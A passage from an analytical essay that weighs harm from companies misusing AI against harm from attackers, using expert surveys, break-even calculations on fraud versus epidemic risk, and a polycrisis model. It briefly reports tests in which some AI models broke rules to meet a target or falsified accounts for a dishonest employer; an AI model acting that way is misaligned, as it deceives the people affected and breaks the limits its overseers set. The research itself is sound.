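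Mandatory disclosure might change companies' behaviour as well as improve the data. Saeri and colleagues cite research on British listed companies, which cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European competitors after the government required them to report the figures. But emissions are easier to count than deceived customers, and a company that admitted to deceiving people would risk a lawsuit.

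### Who already studies corporate harm

The claim that corporate misuse is neglected looks much weaker when work outside AI safety is counted. Competition authorities, consumer protection agencies and securities regulators exist largely to stop companies from harming the public. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US Securities and Exchange Commission had a budget of about $2.1 billion, the Federal Trade Commission about $425 million and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division about $233 million. By comparison, the UK AI Security Institute's budget is about £66 million a year. Total spending on AI safety is harder to add up because much of the work happens inside AI companies.

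Those regulators spend most of their money on cases unrelated to AI, but they spend some on AI cases. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, because its system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. In 2024 the commission acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It cancelled that order in December 2025, so a large budget doesn't guarantee lasting protection.

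Researchers in AI ethics have studied companies' products for years. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate was at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. When researchers repeated the test the next year, the companies had reduced their errors considerably.

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future medical costs instead of their illness. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

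Economists produced most of the good evidence on pricing software and undetected fraud. But much of the ethics research concerns companies that did not intend the harm and could fix it once they knew. Less of it covers managers who know that an AI agent is deceiving people and are happy with the sales.

Regulators can demand documents and impose fines, which AI safety researchers cannot, but they usually act after someone has been hurt. Few test, before a new model goes on sale, whether it will falsify accounts. AI safety researchers can, and Rivasseau, So, Petrova and Burden, and Li and colleagues have all run tests of this kind. This work is recent, and there is little of it compared with the research on biological weapons. Rivasseau complains that most evaluations still look for threats to the company that uses the model.

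So corporate harm in general is not neglected, but much less attention has gone to how AI agents respond to dishonest or reckless employers, especially in the tests developers run before release.

### Neglected compared with what?

A subject can receive little attention because it causes little harm, so counting papers or budgets doesn't settle whether it deserves more attention. One way to judge is to compare the attention a subject gets with the harm it is expected to cause. Another is to estimate what one more researcher could achieve. The two methods often give different answers because the first few people in a field usually pick the most useful work.

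A simple version of the second approach is

B = k × H ÷ N

Here B is the harm that one more person would prevent in a year, H is the expected harm in that year, and N is the number of people already working to reduce it. The factor k measures how easy progress is. If k is 0.1, increasing the workforce by 1 per cent prevents 0.1 per cent of the harm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that corporate misuse of AI does $20 billion of harm a year and 10,000 people work to prevent it, while external attackers do $10 billion of harm a year and 1,000 people work on that. If adding 1% more people reduces the harm by 0.1% in both cases, one more person prevents $200,000 of harm a year by companies or $1 million by attackers. A new researcher would therefore prevent more harm by working on attackers, even though companies do twice as much harm.

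The answer changes if most of those 10,000 people are regulators and lawyers who have never tested an AI model. Counting only the 100 who study how AI agents behave towards a dishonest employer would raise the benefit of adding one more person from $200,000 to $20 million. The $20 million figure is too high because regulators still deter some of the harm, but $200,000 is too low if their work can't replace testing a model before release. People who disagree about whether the problem is neglected often disagree about whom to count as working on it.

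They may also disagree about k. In the tests by Li and colleagues, some models broke rules to meet a target far more often than others. If better training explains much of that difference, a few researchers at one developer could improve how AI agents behave at thousands of companies. The benefit would be smaller if the companies most likely to misuse AI bought a more obedient model from another developer.

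## Estimating the expected harm from each

Experts on AI risk rate attacks and the concentration of power as about equally dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read one another's anonymous reasons between rounds.

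Over three rounds from September to November 2025, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about, to show how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies take no new precautions, and again assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones.

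| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe within five years, without new precautions | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) |
| The same chance with practical precautions | 12% | 11% |
| Experts who put the risk among their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and they overlap along most of their length. The gap in the last row is fewer than ten people.

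These categories match attackers and companies only roughly. The study used the MIT list of 24 risks, which has no category specifically for corporate misuse. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers everything from a government's autonomous weapons to one person misusing a chatbot, but fraud and scams are a separate risk. "Power centralisation" covers AI that concentrates wealth and power in the hands of its owners. That would include a government, or a company that lawfully came to dominate its market, but not the seller of the lethal cleaning product.

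The scale used to measure harm is also a problem. It defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or a loss of at least $100 billion, which equates each death with $100,000. Fraud by American public companies costs an estimated $830 billion a year, about eight times the $100 billion threshold, although the scale describes a loss above that threshold as "economic collapse".

Some of the experts noticed the problem. One wrote that cyberattacks already cost more than the threshold, and another comment made the same point about AI-aided scams. Both put the threshold at $20 billion a year, presumably $100 billion spread over five years. An expert who thinks losses already exceed the threshold should give a probability close to 100 per cent, while one who pictures a million deaths might give 1 per cent. The average of 21 per cent may therefore combine answers to two different questions.

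Saeri and colleagues also warn that their experts specialize in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasting, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The percentages are better evidence of what worries these experts than of how often catastrophes will happen.

### A break-even calculation

A narrower question avoids some of these problems. How much would AI have to increase corporate fraud to do as much harm as it does by making an epidemic more likely? The answer is

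r = (Δp × D × V) ÷ F

Here Δp is the increase in the yearly chance of an epidemic, D is the number of deaths it would cause, V is the value of preventing one death, and F is the yearly cost of fraud. The break-even point, r, is the proportional increase in fraud that would do as much expected harm as the added epidemic risk.

The first two numbers come from the expert survey described earlier and summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert expected that if AI matched a top team of virologists, the yearly chance of an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would rise by 1.2 percentage points.

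The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for V. This figure reflects what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, not the price of a particular person's life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average.

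With F at $830 billion, the calculation has three steps:

- Added deaths a year: 0.012 × 100,000 = 1,200
- Added harm a year: 1,200 × $14.2 million = about $17 billion
- Break-even point: $17 billion ÷ $830 billion = about 2 per cent

The fraud estimate implies that about 100 in every 1,000 large American companies commit fraud in an average year. If AI raised that number to about 102, the extra fraud would cost as much as the extra epidemic risk.

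That makes companies look like the larger threat, but much of the $830 billion may be a transfer to rival companies rather than a net loss to society. Nobody knows what share is a net loss. If it were a tenth, the net loss would be $83 billion and the break-even point would rise to about 21 per cent, or 21 more companies in every 1,000.

The death toll is uncertain too, because 100,000 was only the survey's minimum. An epidemic that killed 10 million people would be a hundred times as deadly, so if AI raised its probability by a hundredth as much (0.012 percentage points), the added expected harm would still be $17 billion. Larger epidemics add more expected harm only if their probability falls more slowly than their death toll rises.

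The table shows what happens if it does. The second row uses an invented increase of 0.1 percentage points. The last two rows come from Righetti's model of attacks by very small groups. The milder scenario is the one described earlier. In the worse one, AI or another technology also helps find a virus that could cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19, and the central estimate of the death toll rises from 2.5 million to 10 million.

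| Source of the added risk | Added deaths a year | Added harm a year | Break-even point, counting all fraud losses | Break-even point, if a tenth are net losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic with 100,000 deaths, chance up 1.2 points | 1,200 | $17 billion | 2% | 21% |
| Epidemic with 10 million deaths, chance up 0.1 points | 10,000 | $142 billion | 17% | 171% |
| Righetti's milder scenario | 12,000 | $170 billion | 21% | 205% |
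| Righetti's worse scenario | 50,000 | $710 billion | 86% | 855% |

A break-even point of 855 per cent means that fraud would have to grow to more than nine times its present level, at which point almost every large company would be committing it. On those assumptions, attackers are clearly the larger threat.

Righetti's figures may be too low for estimating expected harm, which is an average. The 14,000 deaths a year in the milder scenario appear to be the median of many simulations. One simulation in 20 gave more than 305,000 deaths a year, and those simulations alone add at least 15,250 deaths to the average (0.05 × 305,000). Even if all the other simulations had the lowest values consistent with that median, the average would be about 22,000.

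The increase of 1.2 percentage points, however, may be too high. The people surveyed after the laboratory trial would raise their estimate by only 0.5 points if a repeat trial showed that AI helped novices a great deal. Using 0.5 points instead would lower the first break-even point from 2 per cent to just under 1 per cent.

### World deaths and American fraud

The calculation also compares worldwide deaths with fraud in the United States alone. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if an epidemic struck every country equally, about 50 of the 1,200 added deaths would be American. Those deaths would be valued at $0.7 billion, and the break-even point would fall below 0.1 per cent.

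The estimate for American fraud could instead be scaled up to the whole world. American companies make up very roughly half the value of the world's stock markets, so if fraud is as common elsewhere, it costs about $1.7 trillion worldwide and the first break-even point is 1 per cent. Either correction favours the view that companies are the larger threat.

Using an American value for every death has the opposite effect. People in poorer countries can't pay as much to avoid a risk, so a method based on willingness to pay gives their lives a lower value. Using those lower values would reduce the estimate of the added harm from an epidemic, but it would treat a poor person's death as less important, which is hard to defend. The prices also come from different years, though this matters much less. With the US Department of Transportation's 2021 figure of $11.8 million, the first break-even point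 falls from 2.1 to 1.7 per cent.

### Which assumptions change the ranking

The expected harm from terrorists and hostile states depends heavily on the very largest epidemics. Righetti compared several estimates of the average death toll among epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people. Most were between 1 million and 4.5 million. Leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowered the averages to 0.4 million to 1.1 million, so more than half of the expected toll comes from disasters worse than any epidemic of the past hundred years. The forecasters Righetti consulted, especially the specialists, thought human-caused epidemics of that size were far less likely than the historical pattern implies.

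Attackers also do harm every year through cybercrime. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased that by 20 per cent, it would add $100 billion a year, about six times as much as the smallest epidemic in the table.

Computer worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves, could add to this. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI report from July 2026, gives forecasts for a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to break into systems as well as the best attackers. In that scenario, the median forecast of yearly damage from worms that destroy or lock up data rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The report describes its estimates as highly uncertain.

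Cybercrime losses need the same correction as fraud losses, because a ransom moves money from the victim to the criminal. The two are easier to compare with each other than with deaths. If worldwide company fraud costs $1.7 trillion and AI increased fraud and cybercrime by the same percentage, fraud would add more than three times as much harm as cybercrime. But AI probably helps cybercriminals more, since lack of skill used to be their main obstacle, so either fraud or cybercrime could add more harm.

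AI's effect on companies is the estimate with the least evidence. Pricing software raised margins at German petrol stations by about 15 per cent, and training on simulated customers' preferences increased deceptive marketing by 14 per cent, but neither figure measures fraud. If AI increased American fraud by 15 per cent, the added cost would be about $125 billion a year. That is seven times the harm from the smallest epidemic in the table, but less than the harm in either of Righetti's scenarios. If only a tenth of that cost were a net loss, the harm would be about $12 billion, less than in any row of the table. AI might even reduce fraud if it helps auditors more than forgers.

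Counting lawful harm changes the result far more, and this comparison can use deaths instead of dollars. Tobacco kills about 9 million people a year. If cigarette companies' use of AI to attract customers raised that toll by 0.013 per cent, it would add 1,200 deaths, as many as the smallest epidemic adds on average. A rise of 0.6 per cent would match the worse of Righetti's scenarios.

Someone who thinks that most smokers chose freely would blame companies for far fewer of these deaths. If deception causes only 1 per cent of them, or 90,000 a year, AI would have to increase that number by 1.3 per cent to match the smallest epidemic and by 56 per cent to match the worst scenario. The moral judgement about consent therefore changes the break-even point a hundredfold, as much as many of the disputed facts about AI do.

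All these sums leave out outcomes that might never end. Human extinction would prevent every future generation from existing, and a dictatorship that used AI to stay in power indefinitely could deprive future generations of their freedom. One way to compare them is to choose a weight, *w*, for how bad a permanent dictatorship would be relative to extinction. The danger of a coup led from inside a company is then greater than the danger that attackers cause extinction if

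P(coup) × w > P(extinction)

If *w* is one tenth, the coup has to be more than ten times as likely.

The same approach works for smaller disasters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might be as bad as 100 million deaths on their scale instead of one million. At that weight, the expected yearly harm from a coup with a yearly chance of 1 in 83,000 would equal the 1,200 deaths from the smallest epidemic.

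The two illustrative chances of a five-step coup given earlier were 1 in 32 and 1 in 100,000. Spread over ten years, they come to about 1 in 320 and 1 in a million a year. The higher figure would make a coup a greater danger than any epidemic in the table, and the lower would make it less than a tenth as great a danger as the smallest epidemic. The coup would count as corporate misuse only if a company's leader, rather than a head of state, staged it.

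### The objection to sorting harm by actor

States and companies can cause harm together, but every comparison so far assumes that each harm has one culprit. One of the Delphi experts imagined the three largest AI companies gathering enormous amounts of data and selling it to a government, which used it for surveillance. The government would violate people's freedom and the companies would profit from it, so the harm would belong on both sides of the comparison.

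Attackers can also get dangerous capabilities from companies. In another comment, a panelist pointed out that if training a model costs a trillion dollars, stealing it by hacking the company costs far less. Anyone who used the stolen model in an attack would be responsible for the deaths, but a company that had saved money on security would also be partly responsible. In a third comment, a panelist predicted that competition would push companies to release models even when they knew internally that serious harm was probable, as car and chemical makers had done with their products.

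In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), the philosopher Adam Bales gives a further reason to doubt sums that treat each harm separately. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. In Bales's model, AI causes several kinds of harm that together are much worse than the sum of what each would do alone. The combined harm is enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

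The harms compound mainly because some leave a society less able to deal with the others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Responding to cyberattacks and biological threats uses up money and staff, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people can protect themselves, for example by paying for private hospitals, so they have less reason to demand action. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what has gone wrong.

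Such interactions make it impossible to divide the harm neatly between actors. Suppose a cyberattack on hospitals would kill 100 people by itself, and an insurer's wrongful refusals of care would also kill 100. If both happen at once, patients have nowhere else to go and 300 people die. Preventing either one would save 200 lives. If each actor is held responsible for the deaths that stopping it would prevent, the total is 400, though only 300 people died.

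Concentration of power is central to Bales's account of how a polycrisis could become a catastrophe. A few people, companies and countries might receive most of AI's benefits, then use surveillance and autonomous weapons to protect their position, while disinformation made it harder for others to organise against them. This could lead to a totalitarian state, or to corporations with vast economic and political power. Bales tentatively suggests that efforts to prevent a polycrisis should focus on this danger.

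He argues only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve more study, and he deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong. AI might strengthen computer defences more than it strengthens attacks. A dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevented other harms, making the total harm smaller than the separate harms added together. The model gives good reason to distrust exact rankings, but it doesn't show whether companies or attackers are the larger threat.

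Sorting threats by actor still helps in choosing defences. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected that, if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza, keeping models private, strengthening safeguards and requiring screening of DNA orders would cut the yearly epidemic risk by 0.85 percentage points. At 100,000 deaths an epidemic, that reduction would be worth about $12 billion a year. The same measures would not stop a company from falsifying its accounts, because the company pays for its model and orders no DNA. A law requiring companies to keep their AI agents' logs might expose the false accounts, but it would not deter a terrorist who expected to die.

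Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that safeguards built into a model can reduce the danger from weapons and cyberattacks, but that the concentration of power calls for competition policy, labour protections and other market rules. One of their experts called this concentration "difficult to reverse through technical interventions alone".

Some defences protect against both corporate misuse and outside attackers. The Delphi experts gave developers of general-purpose AI and governments the most responsibility for nearly every risk, including those that malicious outsiders cause. A developer that secures its models against theft protects the public from attackers, but it pays the full cost while everyone else gets most of the benefit. If the developer won't spend enough voluntarily, a government that wants to stop the attackers will have to regulate it.
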